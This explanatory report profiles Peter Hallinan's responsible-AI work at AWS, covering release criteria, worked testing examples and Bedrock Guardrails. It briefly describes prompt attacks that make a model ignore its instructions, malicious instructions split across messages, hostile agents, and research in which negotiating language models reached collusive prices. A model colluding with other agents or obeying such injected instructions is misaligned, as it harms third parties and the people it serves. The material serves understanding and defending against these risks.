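# Peter Hallinan on deploying generative AI responsibly at Amazon Web Services

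## Hallinan's role and the risks he sees in generative AI

Peter Hallinan is Director of Responsible AI at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon business that rents computing power and AI models to other organisations. AWS uses "responsible AI" to mean getting the most benefit from an AI system while limiting its risks. Hallinan's public statements are mainly about generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Most generative AI systems are built on a foundation model, a large model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. AWS uses a service called Amazon Bedrock to sell access to its own foundation models, including the Titan and Nova families, and to other companies' models. Much of Hallinan's advice is for deployers, the organisations that build such models into their own products.

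Hallinan holds three degrees from Harvard, including a doctorate. At Blindsight, a company Amazon later bought, he built computer vision products for blind and low-vision people, according to *Peter Hallinan*, his profile on the website of TEDAI, a San Francisco AI conference. He has also been a consulting professor at Stanford's medical school and president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Madagascar. At AWS he leads a team of scientists and engineers who work on open research problems and turn the answers into practices for Amazon's staff and customers.

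His public record is small:

- July 2023: Hallinan's *Amazon Web Services Reaffirms its Commitment to Responsible Generative AI*, a blog post under his name alone.
- November 2023: AWS's *Announcing new tools and capabilities to enable responsible AI innovation*, a post he wrote with Vasi Philomin, then the company's vice president for generative AI.
- Late 2023: a talk at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, with Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who also works part-time for Amazon.
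- 19 November 2025: a post with Rachna Chadha, a technologist at AWS, to launch a guide for teams that build AI applications.
- December 2025: a second re:Invent talk with Kearns, session AIM422, on AI agents. Zenn's *re:Invent 2025* has the text.

TEDAI also listed him as a panellist in 2025.

The two posts from 2023 are company announcements. Both use "we" throughout, a good part of each describes products, and Amazon ran nearly the same text as the July post on its corporate news site. They are good evidence of what AWS chose to tell customers but weaker evidence of what Hallinan thinks. The talks show more of his own reasoning. But software turned his 2025 talk from English into a Japanese article and then translated that article back into English for Zenn, so his points are more dependable than the exact wording.

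### The concerns in the two 2023 posts

The July post appeared the week after Amazon signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety. In it, Hallinan names six things AWS considers when it designs, develops, deploys and operates its models.

Hallinan starts with accuracy. His examples are how closely a summary matches the underlying document and whether a biography is factually correct. These are different tests, because a summary can match its document perfectly and still be false if the document was wrong. He then turns to fairness, asking whether output treats demographic groups similarly. He gives no example for intellectual property, but he later describes a feature of CodeWhisperer, AWS's programming assistant, that shows programmers the licence for code it suggests.

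Appropriate use differs from the other five risks because much of it depends on who deploys the model and for what job. Hallinan's examples are requests for legal advice, medical diagnoses and illegal activities, all of which a system might filter out. A law firm may want an assistant that gives legal advice while a shoe shop does not, but hardly any business wants one that helps with a crime. Toxicity means hate speech, profanity and insults. Privacy, last on his list, covers both personal information and the prompts that customers send. Protecting prompts is as much a commercial promise as an ethical one, since few companies would send confidential documents to a cloud service that might expose them.

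Hallinan does not rank the six risks or give figures for how often AWS's models fail on any of them. He concedes that the company does not have all the answers.

In the November post, Hallinan and Philomin describe bias and explainability as problems that were common before generative AI, and hallucination and toxicity as new problems unique to foundation models. Explainability, which is missing from the July list, concerns whether anyone can work out why a system produced a given output. Hallucination is output that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported by its source, so it covers much of what Hallinan had put under accuracy in July.

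Calling toxicity a risk "unique" to generative AI is too strong, because any program that composes sentences can compose an abusive one. A foundation model mainly widens the range of abuse that a developer has to anticipate. Generative AI also complicates older problems such as bias, which is harder to find in a system that writes essays than in one that answers yes or no.

### AWS's eight dimensions

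AWS groups these concerns with several others under eight "dimensions" of responsible AI. Hallinan and Philomin named all eight in November 2023, and AWS's overview page, *Responsible AI*, defines each in one line. The last column roughly matches the dimensions to the July concerns, a pairing AWS does not make itself.

| Dimension | What AWS means by it | Nearest concern from July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
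| Fairness | Considering effects on different groups of people | Fairness |
| Explainability | Understanding and evaluating a system's output | None |
| Privacy and security | Obtaining, using and protecting data and models properly | Privacy |
| Safety | Preventing harmful output and misuse | Toxicity, appropriate use |
| Controllability | Having ways to monitor and steer a system's behaviour | None |
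| Veracity and robustness | Getting correct output, even from unexpected or hostile input | Accuracy |
| Governance | Building good practice into the supply chain, deployers included | None |
| Transparency | Letting people make informed choices about their dealings with a system | None |

Intellectual property has no dimension of its own. AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), the guide that Hallinan and Chadha launched, has ten dimensions because it separates privacy from security and veracity from robustness.

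The Lens illustrates these risks with an application that writes descriptions of condominiums for sale from public and private records. AWS asks whether the text is equally welcoming to every group of buyers and whether the condominium has the features described. The text may also reveal private details about the owner or past occupants. If the application handles pictures too, someone has to check uploaded ones for unsafe content and generated ones for accuracy.

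In the December 2025 talk on Zenn, Hallinan's main point about the dimensions is that a model has these properties whether or not its developer made decisions about them. A model whose developer never thought about fairness still has some degree of fairness, which a customer can measure. He sees the purpose of responsible AI as getting people to make such decisions openly, weighing a service's benefits against its risks. He does not expect every team to optimise every property, and he thinks a team may leave one for later as long as it discloses that.

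### Why open-ended output is harder to judge

Measuring a property requires defining it, and good definitions are scarce for generative AI. Kearns explains why in *Responsible AI in the generative era*, a 2023 essay for Amazon Science, by comparing a text generator with a model that predicts whether people will repay loans.

The lender trains its model on records of past loans, which include each applicant's work history, finances and education, and whether the applicant repaid. Because the model performs a single task, the lender can define fairness as a number. Kearns suggests the false-rejection rate, which is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model wrongly marks as likely to default. The lender can train the model to keep the rates for men and women within one percentage point of each other, and an auditor can check the finished model by estimating both rates. The lender still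 has to choose a measure of fairness. Kearns also mentions equal overall error rates, and a model can meet that standard while failing the other.

The same exercise is harder with a text generator. Kearns imagines a prompt in which a Dr. Hanson studies a patient's chart, and proposes that the continuations should use "he" and "she" about equally often. It is less clear whether the same should hold for nurses, firefighters, pilots and professors, or for a prompt that gives Dr. Hanson a beard. A player in the Women's National Basketball Association should presumably not be "he" half the time. Differences in tone are harder to deal with than pronouns. A model might write about women in a very slightly cooler tone than about men, and Kearns judged that the tools of the time for measuring sentiment were too coarse to detect it.

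An auditor can count the loan model's mistakes for each of its two possible answers. A text generator has no fixed list of answers, and what counts as fair depends on the context, so a fairness test covers only the prompts its designers thought to include.

Privacy is also harder to define for generative AI. Kearns explains that if a loan model predicts a default with 100% confidence, the score reveals that the applicant's record was probably in the training data. Developers can guard against this kind of leak with techniques that limit how much any single record influences the output. A text generator can leak training data more subtly. When a user asks for help with a program, it may reproduce someone else's code with the variable names changed to match the user's own, which a search for exact copies would miss.

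Kearns then turns to problems that narrow prediction models do not have. On toxicity, he asks whether a system should suppress an offensive passage that it clearly labels as a quotation. Hallinan's July post gives no example for intellectual property, but Kearns offers a painting of a skateboarding cat in the style of Andy Warhol. The picture copies no existing work, but people may still object if the model learned the style from Warhol's images.

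Michael Kearns illustrates hallucination with a request for papers he has written. A language model builds its answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so it produces realistic titles and plausible co-authors for papers that don't exist. Inventing details this way is harmless in a fairy tale. Kearns was describing the models of early 2023, and he already recommended connecting a model to a database of genuine citations to address the problem.

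Fairness and privacy can still be measured. Kearns advises testing a general model for the specific job it will do. For example, a lender using one for credit decisions would test it in much the same way as a narrow model. Hallinan's insistence on narrow use cases is based on the same idea.

### Statistical models and ordinary software

In December 2025, Hallinan himself saw the problem as one of expectations. Generative AI had brought many people into a once-small field, and he thought the industry was still only partway to understanding that AI is different from clever software. Ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer, while a statistical model draws inferences from data. According to Zenn's text, he saw several practical consequences of this difference.

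Hallinan said that a team can describe an ordinary program in plain English but has to specify a statistical model with a dataset of the behaviour it wants. He gave the example of a personal assistant that knows its user's tastes, and asked where the dataset of all that person's preferences is and whether the person would want anyone to store it. The claim fits a model trained for one task better than it fits a foundation model, which a deployer can instruct partly in words. Even then, the deployer needs test cases to find out whether the instructions worked.

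Testing generative AI also involves more people than testing ordinary software. Buyers of ordinary software expect it to work as delivered, and its developer is responsible for the quality. The developer of a model has to guess what inputs the model will receive, and privacy rules often prevent the developer from seeing them. Hallinan said AWS does not see the prompts customers send to models on Bedrock. Deployers know their own data, so they also have to test the model, and sometimes end users do too.

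Upgrades are another risk. People expect a new version of ordinary software to be at least as good as the old one for every input, but a new version of a model is better only on average, or on whatever measure its developer chose, and some users may find it worse. A hypothetical banking assistant, for example, might answer 10,000 questions, most of them in English.

| Questions | Version 1, correct | Version 2, correct |
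|---|---|---|
| English (9,000) | 8,100 (90%) | 8,460 (94%) |
| Spanish (1,000) | 800 (80%) | 700 (70%) |
| All (10,000) | 8,900 (89%) | 9,160 (91.6%) |

The developer sees a gain of 2.6 percentage points in overall accuracy and releases version 2. Spanish speakers now get 300 wrong answers, up from 200. At a second bank, where six in ten questions are in Spanish, the same upgrade would reduce overall accuracy from 84% to 79.6%. Hallinan made the general point that performance is a function of both the system and the test data.

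Hallinan draws the contrast too sharply, since ordinary software updates break things too. But a programmer who finds such a fault can usually fix it and keep the improvement. In the invented case, the gains in English might not be possible without the losses in Spanish, and someone would have to decide whether to accept both.

His last contrast concerns explanation. An ordinary program has a single chain of logic from input to output, but the developer of a statistical model could have released thousands or even millions of others with the same measured performance and different logic. Suppose two loan models are both right 90% of the time, but one relies mostly on savings and the other on work history. They may disagree about a particular applicant. If the lender turns her down, both the decision and the reason she hears depend on which model the lender happened to pick. This is a more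 awkward problem than opacity, because even a complete understanding of the chosen model would not show that it was the right choice.

### Agents, and what the posts leave out

The December 2025 talk also covered a kind of harm that the 2023 posts do not mention. The talk was about agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and can act through other software. Hallinan thought the effective agents of that time worked closely with people and had a single company answerable for them. Over the next year or two, he expected agents to take on longer tasks, infer tasks without an explicit request, and interact far more with other businesses' systems.

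He pictured a small beach restaurant with a landline, where so many travellers' agents phone to book that the staff cannot keep up. Cancellations would also hurt a restaurant with so few tables. Airlines face a similar problem, since some used data on how people behave to set a policy of letting passengers cancel within 24 hours of buying a ticket, and agents would change that calculation. Even if every call to the restaurant were accurate, polite and lawful, the burden would fall on somebody who never chose to use AI. None of the six concerns from July 2023 covers that. In the same session, Kearns used the 2008 financial crisis as a comparison to make a related point, that agents that each act sensibly can still produce a bad result together.

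In their 2023 posts, Hallinan and Philomin do not discuss the possibility that a model could help someone make a weapon, or that people could lose control of AI systems. A filter for illegal activities might stop some requests about weapons, and controllability is one of the eight dimensions, but they do not address either danger directly. They also leave out cheating and the disruption of work, which Kearns covers in his essay. In the 2025 session, Kearns, rather than Hallinan, described the most extreme case, an agent with unlimited access to outside resources that makes irreversible military or medical decisions. He said he knew of no system close to it at the time.

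The most likely reason is the audience. In the November 2025 announcement, Chadha and Hallinan describe the Lens as a guide to building a targeted application, "not a frontier model", and a bank that wants a better chatbot has little need for a chapter on weapons. This explains the 2023 posts less well, because in them AWS also describes how it builds its own foundation models, and a developer cannot assume that a model will only be used as its first customers intended. Amazon as a company joined the debate in September 2026, when it called for "rigorous testing" and safeguards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

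## How Hallinan would specify and test a system

Hallinan advises anyone building with AI to start with a job narrow enough to measure. He described the full procedure in his December 2025 talk, and Zenn's text has the steps in this order:

1. Choose a narrow use case, meaning one specific job for the system.
2. List the benefits and the harmful events that might follow, while assuming as little as possible about which AI solution will do the job.
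3. Turn each benefit and risk into at least one release criterion, a measured threshold that the system must meet before anyone puts it into use.
4. Plan the datasets for testing those criteria and for building the system.
5. Design the system.
6. Evaluate it against the criteria.

Hallinan called the third step very difficult, but said that doing it properly makes everything after it go more smoothly. It also matters that this step comes before the design, because a team that doesn't have a system yet can't choose criteria its system happens to pass.

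Other organisations give similar advice. Microsoft has its teams define "Responsible Release Criteria" under its Responsible AI Standard. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends setting acceptable limits for performance and planning what to do when a system goes outside them. AWS also taught nearly the same steps in a session at re:Invent 2024, according to AWSInsider (2024). Hallinan particularly stresses how narrow the use case must be.

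### Why face recognition is not a use case

Hallinan said that finding missing children is a use case, and so is finding particular actors in a video library, but building a face recognition service is not. AWS gives the same two examples in *Use case*, a page of its Responsible AI Lens, and tells teams to consider applying the framework to each job separately, even if one system will do both.

The two jobs can share a model, but its mistakes have very different consequences in each. The International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children worked with AWS on a platform that compares millions of online photos with the centre's database, hoping to produce leads for police (SiliconANGLE, 2019). If a system like that overlooks a photo, a child may stay missing, and if it flags the wrong child, police may question an innocent family. When the same errors happen in a video library, an editor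 misses a scene or wastes a few seconds. AWS suggests rating each harmful event separately for likelihood and severity. False matches might be more common in the video library and still matter far less.

Amazon has made a similar distinction in its rules for Rekognition, its face recognition service. When Amazon first barred police from using the service, for one year, it still let organisations use Rekognition to find missing children and trafficking victims.

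### A worked example

Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score from 0 to 100, and the customer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a match. Recall is the share of true matches that the system finds. Precision is the share of the system's reported matches that are true. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, but it can only reduce recall or leave it unchanged.

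The numbers in this example are invented. One test set has 200 photos of missing children and 10,000 photos of other children. The second has 2,000 video frames that show a certain actor and 10,000 that don't. For simplicity, the system has the same error rates on both. At a threshold of 80, it finds 95% of the true matches and wrongly flags 5% of the other images. At 95, it finds 70% and wrongly flags 0.2%.

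| Job | Threshold | True matches found | False matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing children | 80 | 190 of 200 | 500 | 95% | 27.5% |
| Missing children | 95 | 140 of 200 | 20 | 70% | 87.5% |
| Actor | 80 | 1,900 of 2,000 | 500 | 95% | 79.2% |
| Actor | 95 | 1,400 of 2,000 | 20 | 70% | 98.6% |

Of these two thresholds, 80 is better for finding missing children. Reviewers would have to check 690 photos, most of them false matches, but the higher threshold would miss another 50 photos of missing children. For the video library, 95 is better. Only 20 of the 1,420 results would be wrong. The system would miss 600 frames, but actors usually stay on screen for many frames in a row, so the editor would probably still find the scene.

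The choice of threshold for the children also depends on how many photos the charity running the search has to check. Among a million photos of other children, a 5% error rate would produce 50,000 false leads, and the charity would have to raise the threshold or search fewer photos.

Suppose the charity's release criterion is a recall of at least 90%. The system scored 95% on a sample of 200 photos, so its true recall could be higher or lower. A confidence interval gives a plausible range for the true recall. Under the Wilson method, a standard formula for percentages, the 95% confidence interval for 190 out of 200 runs from 91.0% to 97.3%. The whole range is above 90%, so the system meets the criterion. If the charity had only 40 photos and the system found 38, the score would still be 95%, but the interval would run from 83.5% to 98.6%. The charity could not rule out a recall below 90%,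 so it would need to test more photos.

The formula assumes that the test photos are independent of each other and representative of the photos the system will process in use. Two hundred photos of 20 children are weaker evidence than one photo each of 200 children, and results on sharp school portraits are a poor guide to performance on blurry pictures from the internet.

Release criteria can also conflict. Suppose the charity also wanted a precision of at least 50%, so that reviewers would not waste most of their time. Neither threshold in the table would meet both criteria. The charity could try a threshold in between, improve the system or relax one of the criteria. AWS's *Consider trade-offs between release criteria* advises teams to work out which measures conflict, reconsider their thresholds and record the reasons for the final choice.

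### Why developers and deployers both need tests

At a threshold of 80, the invented system had the same error rates on both datasets, but its precision was 27.5% on one and 79.2% on the video library, where true matches were more common. As with the banking assistant, the result depends on the test data as well as the system.

Hallinan therefore wants developers to build a set of tests alongside each system, based on the uses they expect, and deployers to keep their own separate set. He acknowledged that this was not yet standard industry practice. Amazon Science's *Responsible AI in the wild* lists a similar problem, "last mile" effects with customers and end users, among the practical challenges that academics working with AWS had not known about.

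AWS publishes some of what it knows as a developer in AI Service Cards. It launched them with three cards, including one for face matching (AWS, 2022). Each card covers a service's intended uses and limitations, the choices behind its design and advice on deploying it. In the face-matching card, AWS compares two applications that check a selfie against a passport-style photo. One unlocks a phone with a sharp, well-lit picture from the phone's camera. The other opens a door with a blurrier picture from a camera at the entrance. AWS expects the two applications' error rates to differ even if both customers set everything up perfectly, and it recommends that customers test the service on their own images.

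The card also reports a test by an accredited outside laboratory, iBeta, which used clear images of people in six groups that differed by skin tone and gender. At a threshold of 95, Rekognition recognised at least 99.97% of true matches in every group and correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of pairs showing different people, which allows about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons. That risk is tiny for a phone that compares one face with its owner's. But at the same rate, searching for one face among a million others would produce about one false match, even with images as clear as iBeta's.

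In their November 2023 post for AWS, Hallinan and Philomin admitted that companies had to spend days finding benchmarks, setting up tools and running tests, and repeat the work for every new use case. Model Evaluation in Amazon Bedrock helps by letting a customer compare several models on a chosen task, such as summarising documents. Software can score the answers for accuracy, robustness and toxicity, using either the customer's own test data or a public dataset. The customer's staff or workers provided by AWS can score qualities such as relevance and brand voice. Public datasets save time, but by Hallinan's argument they can't replace tests on the customer's data.

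### Using the Responsible AI Lens

AWS turned the procedure into the Responsible AI Lens, a set of questions and best practices that it presented at re:Invent 2025, according to AWS's *Architecting for AI excellence*. A team loads the Lens into AWS's Well-Architected Tool and works through eight areas. The first five match the first five steps of Hallinan's procedure. In the last three, the team decides whether the evidence justifies release, explains the system's intended uses and limitations to the people who will rely on it, and monitors the system until it is retired.

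Hallinan said the Lens was for people who are not experts in machine learning. But AWS leaves each team to find the best metrics for its own release criteria. Hallinan said that for a lot of properties the scientific literature has too many metrics to choose from, but that builders have to do the work anyway. A beginner gets useful questions from the Lens but still has to make some of the hardest technical choices alone.

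AWS presents every item in the Lens as a consideration rather than a requirement, lets builders decide which ones apply, and warns them against using it as a compliance checklist.

### General-purpose models and small deployers

The procedure works best when a team knows what its system is for. AWS says in the Lens that the framework is "not appropriate" for a system meant to chat with anyone about anything. That excludes much of generative AI, including AWS's own foundation models. Developers release a foundation model before most of its uses are known, so they cannot list every harmful event, let alone set a threshold for each.

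Deployers can fill part of this gap, because a bank or a charity at least knows what it will use the system for. But a general assistant may get a different task with every prompt. Testing a sample of likely uses would be a sensible start for its developer, but would miss rare uses, some of which could be among the most harmful.

Jenn Kosar, who leads PwC's AI assurance business, told a TEDAI panel in 2025 that the largest organisations have the resources and motivation to build such checks, while smaller ones and startups may lack either or have no obligation to build them (PwC, *How do you govern AI globally?*, 2026). Her business sells checks of this kind, so she has an interest in saying this, but the invented charity example supports her point. If the charity's system finds 95% of true matches, the charity needs about 140 photos of missing children to show that recall is above 90%, and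 about 840 to show this separately for six demographic groups.

Hallinan thinks a team may leave work for later if it says so, which allows a reply to both objections. A developer can publish a list of the uses it tested, and a charity can admit that it had only 40 photos. If a system fails a criterion, AWS's *Address unmet release criteria* advises the team to document the limitations and ask stakeholders whether the business goals still justify release.

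This is much better than hiding the gaps, but it relies on the builder's good faith. A team can lower a threshold after a poor result, or release the system anyway. Written reasons would help an outside auditor spot this, but the Lens is voluntary and nobody has to show an auditor anything. Disclosure also does little for people who never chose the system. If police questioned a family because of a false match, a note about the charity's small test set would not help them.

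### What changes with agents

Hallinan thinks much of this advice also applies to agents, since they too are built around foundation models. He explains the differences most fully in the December 2025 talk. Mike Diamond, who leads AWS's responsible AI products, taught a session on agents in April 2026, according to HumanX's *Building agentic AI you can trust*. Kelly (2026), in *Trust and security top of mind*, reported that governance, observability and security are a focus of the agent strategy that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, outlined in December 2025.

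A narrow agent can still have ordinary release criteria. Hallinan's example is an IT support agent that should refuse legal questions. Its builder can send it a set of them and measure how often the safeguard rejects them.

A fixed list of questions is not enough to test an agent that deals with changing information and other agents. Hallinan said that builders need simulated environments, and mentioned early ones from Meta and the UK government's AI safety institute. One of his examples of a future task is using air miles to find a business-class ticket to Paris when airlines release the seats a few at a time. To test an agent on this task, a builder could simulate an airline that releases seats over several weeks and whose website is down on some days. Hallinan also advised builders to plan for hostile agents and for an agent that runs out of money halfway through a task.

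To protect privacy, builders have to trace data through people, other agents, software components and logs. Hallinan described an agent, Alice, that properly gives a credit card number to a second agent, Bob, and a social security number to a third, Chris. But Bob and Chris have the same owner and share a memory store, so the owner has both numbers together. A test that examined each exchange separately would miss the problem, because each is acceptable on its own.

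Kearns raised a related concern about data within a single agent. Language models convert data into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar things close together, and this conversion may not preserve the boundaries people draw between kinds of data. An agent shopping for plane tickets might consider how its user's shares have been doing when deciding whether to pay for first class. Kearns thought a human assistant would not do this.

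Strain on third parties is especially hard to turn into a release criterion. A developer could limit its agent to one phone call per booking, and the agent would pass. But if 300 travellers had such agents call Hallinan's beach restaurant on the same evening, the staff would still get 300 calls. A simulation with many agents could reveal the problem, but a developer acting alone could not solve it. As another example of harm between agents, Kearns cited research in which language models negotiating over prices reached outcomes that regulators would consider collusion.

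Hallinan thinks agents also require people to think differently about trust. Before one agent works with another, it needs to find out who owns the other agent and what help it can offer, and decide how much information to share and how much of its budget to spend on the exchange. A developer could reduce the risk by having its agent trust no other agents, but Hallinan argued that this would prevent the productive exchanges that make agents worth having. For example, an agent can't book a hotel room without revealing its user's travel dates.

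Hallinan expects agents to need support from norms, technical standards and regulation, similar to the support that helps people manage despite imperfect decisions about trust. His example of a norm is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. He said it has worked fairly well even though no law backs it.

Security engineers often use "zero trust" in a milder sense than Hallinan did. They mean that a system should verify every request, even one from inside the company's own network, and such a system can still share information. His objection is therefore stronger against agents that refuse to share anything than against agents that check before they share. Verification would still leave part of his problem unsolved, because proof of who owns an agent does not show what the owner will do with a credit card number.

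Hallinan prefers "stewardship" to "governance" for looking after a world of interacting agents, because he sees it as a job for a community, with regulation as only one part and no single person in charge. The community would also have to find ways to pay for shared services, such as the detector for Amazon's image watermarks, which he said would go down if billions of agents started using it. He did not explain who would pay, or who would be responsible for harm that no single agent caused. If the restaurant owner complained to the companies behind the 300 agents, each could truthfully reply that its agent had called only once.

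## Filters, watermarks and copyright protection in AWS products

In his July 2023 post, Hallinan named three places where AWS tries to prevent problems such as insults and leaks of personal details: the collection of training data, the foundation model, and the software that processes prompts and outputs. AWS built its Titan models to remove harmful content from the data customers supplied for customisation, reject some prompts and filter the answers.

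A bank that rents a model has little control over the first two, because the developer has usually trained the model already and sells the same one to every customer. The bank has much more control over prompts and outputs. AWS's main product for controlling them is Bedrock Guardrails, a configurable service that checks the text passing in each direction between the customer's application and the model.

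### One request to a bank's assistant

Several of a bank's rules could affect a single message to its AI assistant. For example, a customer might give her name and account number, complain that the branch staff are idiots, and ask whether she should move her savings into shares.

A company can block a topic in a guardrail by describing it briefly in ordinary language. Hallinan and Philomin used investment advice as their example in the November 2023 post for AWS. If a bank blocked that topic and a customer asked for such advice, the guardrail would probably stop her question and return a message that the bank wrote in advance. The guardrail also checks the model's answers for blocked topics, in case an innocent question produces share tips.

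Content filters screen for categories such as hate speech, insults, sexual language and violence, and the bank sets a threshold for each. A strict threshold for insults might block this customer's complaint about the staff even if it is fair.

The filters for personal data can reject a prompt that contains a name or an email address, or mask those details in an answer. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock now available with new safety filters* demonstrates masking with a summary of a call about a hotel booking. The summary was supposed to have the caller's name, email address and booking number at the top, and the guardrail masked all three. Customers can also define their own patterns. The pattern for the booking number was any eight characters from 0 to 9 and A to F, which would also match a date written as 20240423. A bank that used a similar pattern for account numbers would need to test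 it on ordinary messages first.

Word lists are the simplest kind of rule. A bank can ban profanity and up to 10,000 phrases of its own, each no longer than three words. The list catches a competitor's name but not an indirect reference such as "the bank across the road".

The November 2023 preview of Guardrails offered only topic blocking and content filters for four categories, so it could not mask personal data such as account numbers. Hallinan and Philomin promised that filters for personal data and specific words would come soon, and AWS included them in the general release in April 2024. That release also added filters for criminal activity and for prompt attacks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its instructions.

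### Two checks on hallucination

None of these rules can identify a false answer that is polite and relevant. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed publicly reported failures of chatbots and similar systems, and found that misinformation was the most common problem, at more than a third of incidents. They also point out that a filter needs a reliable source of facts to check whether an answer is true.

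AWS's first remedy was the contextual grounding check, which it launched in July 2024. The check scores whether a source supplied by the customer supports the answer and whether the answer is relevant to the user's question. Anubhav Mishra, the AWS product manager for Guardrails, explained in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon updates its commitment to responsible use of generative AI* (2024) that both scores are needed because a model can take everything from a company's data and still not answer the question.

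For example, a bank's price list might give an overdraft fee of $12 a month and a savings rate of 3%. If a customer asks about the overdraft fee, "$5 a month" fails because the list doesn't support it, and "savings earn 3%" fails because it's irrelevant. "$12 a month" passes both tests, even if the bank has raised the fee to $15 and forgotten to update the list, because the check doesn't test whether the source is correct. AWS says the check filters more than 75% of hallucinated answers when a model summarises documents or answers from retrieved ones.

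Automated Reasoning checks, which AWS previewed in December 2024 and made generally available in August 2025, test an answer against formal rules. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) demonstrates them with a mortgage policy. The customer uploads a document, and the service turns it into logical rules about variables such as the deposit and the applicant's credit score. When the assistant answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables, and the service checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

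Suppose a bank grants a mortgage if the applicant has a deposit of at least 20% and a credit score of at least 680, and refuses it otherwise. The assistant tells three applicants that they qualify:

| What the applicant has told the assistant | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Deposit of 25%, credit score of 700 | Valid: the answer follows from the rules |
| Deposit of 10%, credit score of 700 | Invalid: the answer contradicts the rules |
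| Deposit of 25%, no credit score given | Satisfiable: the answer may be right, depending on the score |

The third result is especially useful, because it tells the bank what the assistant should have asked.

The logic is dependable, but errors may arise when text is translated into it. If an applicant says she can put down "about a fifth", a language model has to determine whether that means 20%. If it gets this wrong, the proof will be valid but based on the wrong down payment. This is presumably why AWS claims "up to 99%" accuracy, rather than 100%, for a method based on proof. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes tools, released in June 2026, that revise a customer's rules until they pass the customer's tests. Rules adjusted to fit one set of questions may still fail on others, so customers who use these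 tools should keep some tests back.

AWS acknowledges other limits in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, its documentation for the checks. They work only in US English, do not protect against prompt attacks and ignore anything for which the rules have no variable. AWS gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the check may mark his statement as valid. A bank could have the same problem with forged payslips.

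The checks report their findings to the application but don't block anything. The application has to decide whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information, so the checks provide no protection if their findings are ignored.

### Guardrails in late 2026

Guardrails now has six kinds of safeguard: content filters, blocked topics, personal-data filters, word lists, contextual grounding and Automated Reasoning. The content filters have covered images as well as text since March 2025. Customers can also use Guardrails with models outside Bedrock, including OpenAI's and Google's, according to the AWS product page *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

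Most of the newest additions are for agents. An agent may take dozens of steps to complete one request, and reading a web page carries different risks from sending an email. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes a tool that lets developers choose different checks for each step. The tool returns scores, and the developer decides whether to block, retry, log or allow the step. A day later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that developers could apply Guardrails to an agent's calls to other software and to the results of its actions.

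On 29 November 2026 AWS began a limited preview of checks that consider earlier parts of a session, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026). An attacker can spread a malicious instruction over several messages that each look harmless. Checks can also mistake an ordinary request for an attack, such as when a user tells a coding agent to ignore certain files. AWS gave no figures for how well the new checks handle either case. Days later it announced Greenlight, a separate service meant to keep agents within their limits, according to Netzwoche's *AWS lanciert Tools für vertrauenswürdige KI-Agenten* (2026).

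Session history would help with only part of the privacy problem Hallinan described, in which the agents Bob and Chris each receive one piece of Alice's data and pool it in a shared memory. The history, which the application running Alice supplies for the check, could show that Alice gave away both pieces, but not that Bob and Chris had the same owner.

### What the 85% figure means

When AWS released Guardrails in April 2024, it said the service could help customers block "as much as 85% more harmful content" than the protection "natively provided by some foundation models" on Bedrock. In the announcement, AWS did not name the models or the test data, or say how often Guardrails blocked harmless content.

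The claim is about an improvement, so its meaning depends on how many harmful prompts the model already stops. If a model on its own stops 40 of 100, stopping 85% more would bring the total to 74. If it stops only 10, the total would be 18 or 19, and over 80 would still get through. A model that already stops 55 could not improve by 85%, because the total would exceed 100. The words "as much as" and "some" also mean that AWS was describing its best result.

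Later versions of the claim are worded less carefully. SiliconANGLE reported that Guardrails blocks up to 85% of harmful content compared with the models' own protection, which sounds like a share of the total. AWS did begin to claim a share in March 2025, when *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) gave a figure of up to 88% of harmful text and images. Elsewhere AWS described the 88% as "accuracy", which also counts harmless content that is correctly allowed. If 1% of requests were harmful, a filter that never blocked anything would be 99% accurate.

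Independent results are less favorable. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrail systems with examples based on more than 150 policy documents from governments, companies and professional bodies. Bedrock's guardrail caught 80% of the harmful examples in cybersecurity, 53% in finance, 33% in law and 27% of those based on the EU's AI Act. The best system in finance, one of IBM's Granite Guardian models, caught 86%, while Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none.

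Some of the team work for Virtue AI, a company that sells AI security, but the test is better evidence than AWS's announcement because it shows results by subject and compares competing products. The test doesn't directly contradict the 85% claim, which measured something else. A bank that added its own blocked topics might do better than 53%, and AWS has changed Guardrails since the test. Because the results vary so widely, a bank has good reason to follow Hallinan's advice and test the service on its own data.

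A test of a filter would have to count false alarms as well as harmful requests. Suppose a bank's assistant receives 100,000 requests a month, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the bank tries three filter settings. The rates are invented.

| Setting | Harmful stopped | Harmful let through | Harmless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 55%, false alarms 0.5% | 550 | 450 | 495 |
| Medium: catches 75%, false alarms 2% | 750 | 250 | 1,980 |
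| Strict: catches 90%, false alarms 8% | 900 | 100 | 7,920 |

On the strict setting, about nine in ten of the blocked requests are harmless, even though the false-alarm rate is only 8%, because there are 99 harmless requests for every harmful one. Compared with the lenient setting, the bank would annoy 7,425 more people to stop another 350 harmful requests. That could be worthwhile if the harmful requests were attempts at fraud, but probably not if they were mostly swearing.

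The model might still refuse some of the harmful requests that got past the filter. But the bank couldn't assume the two defences were independent, because a cleverly worded request might get past both.

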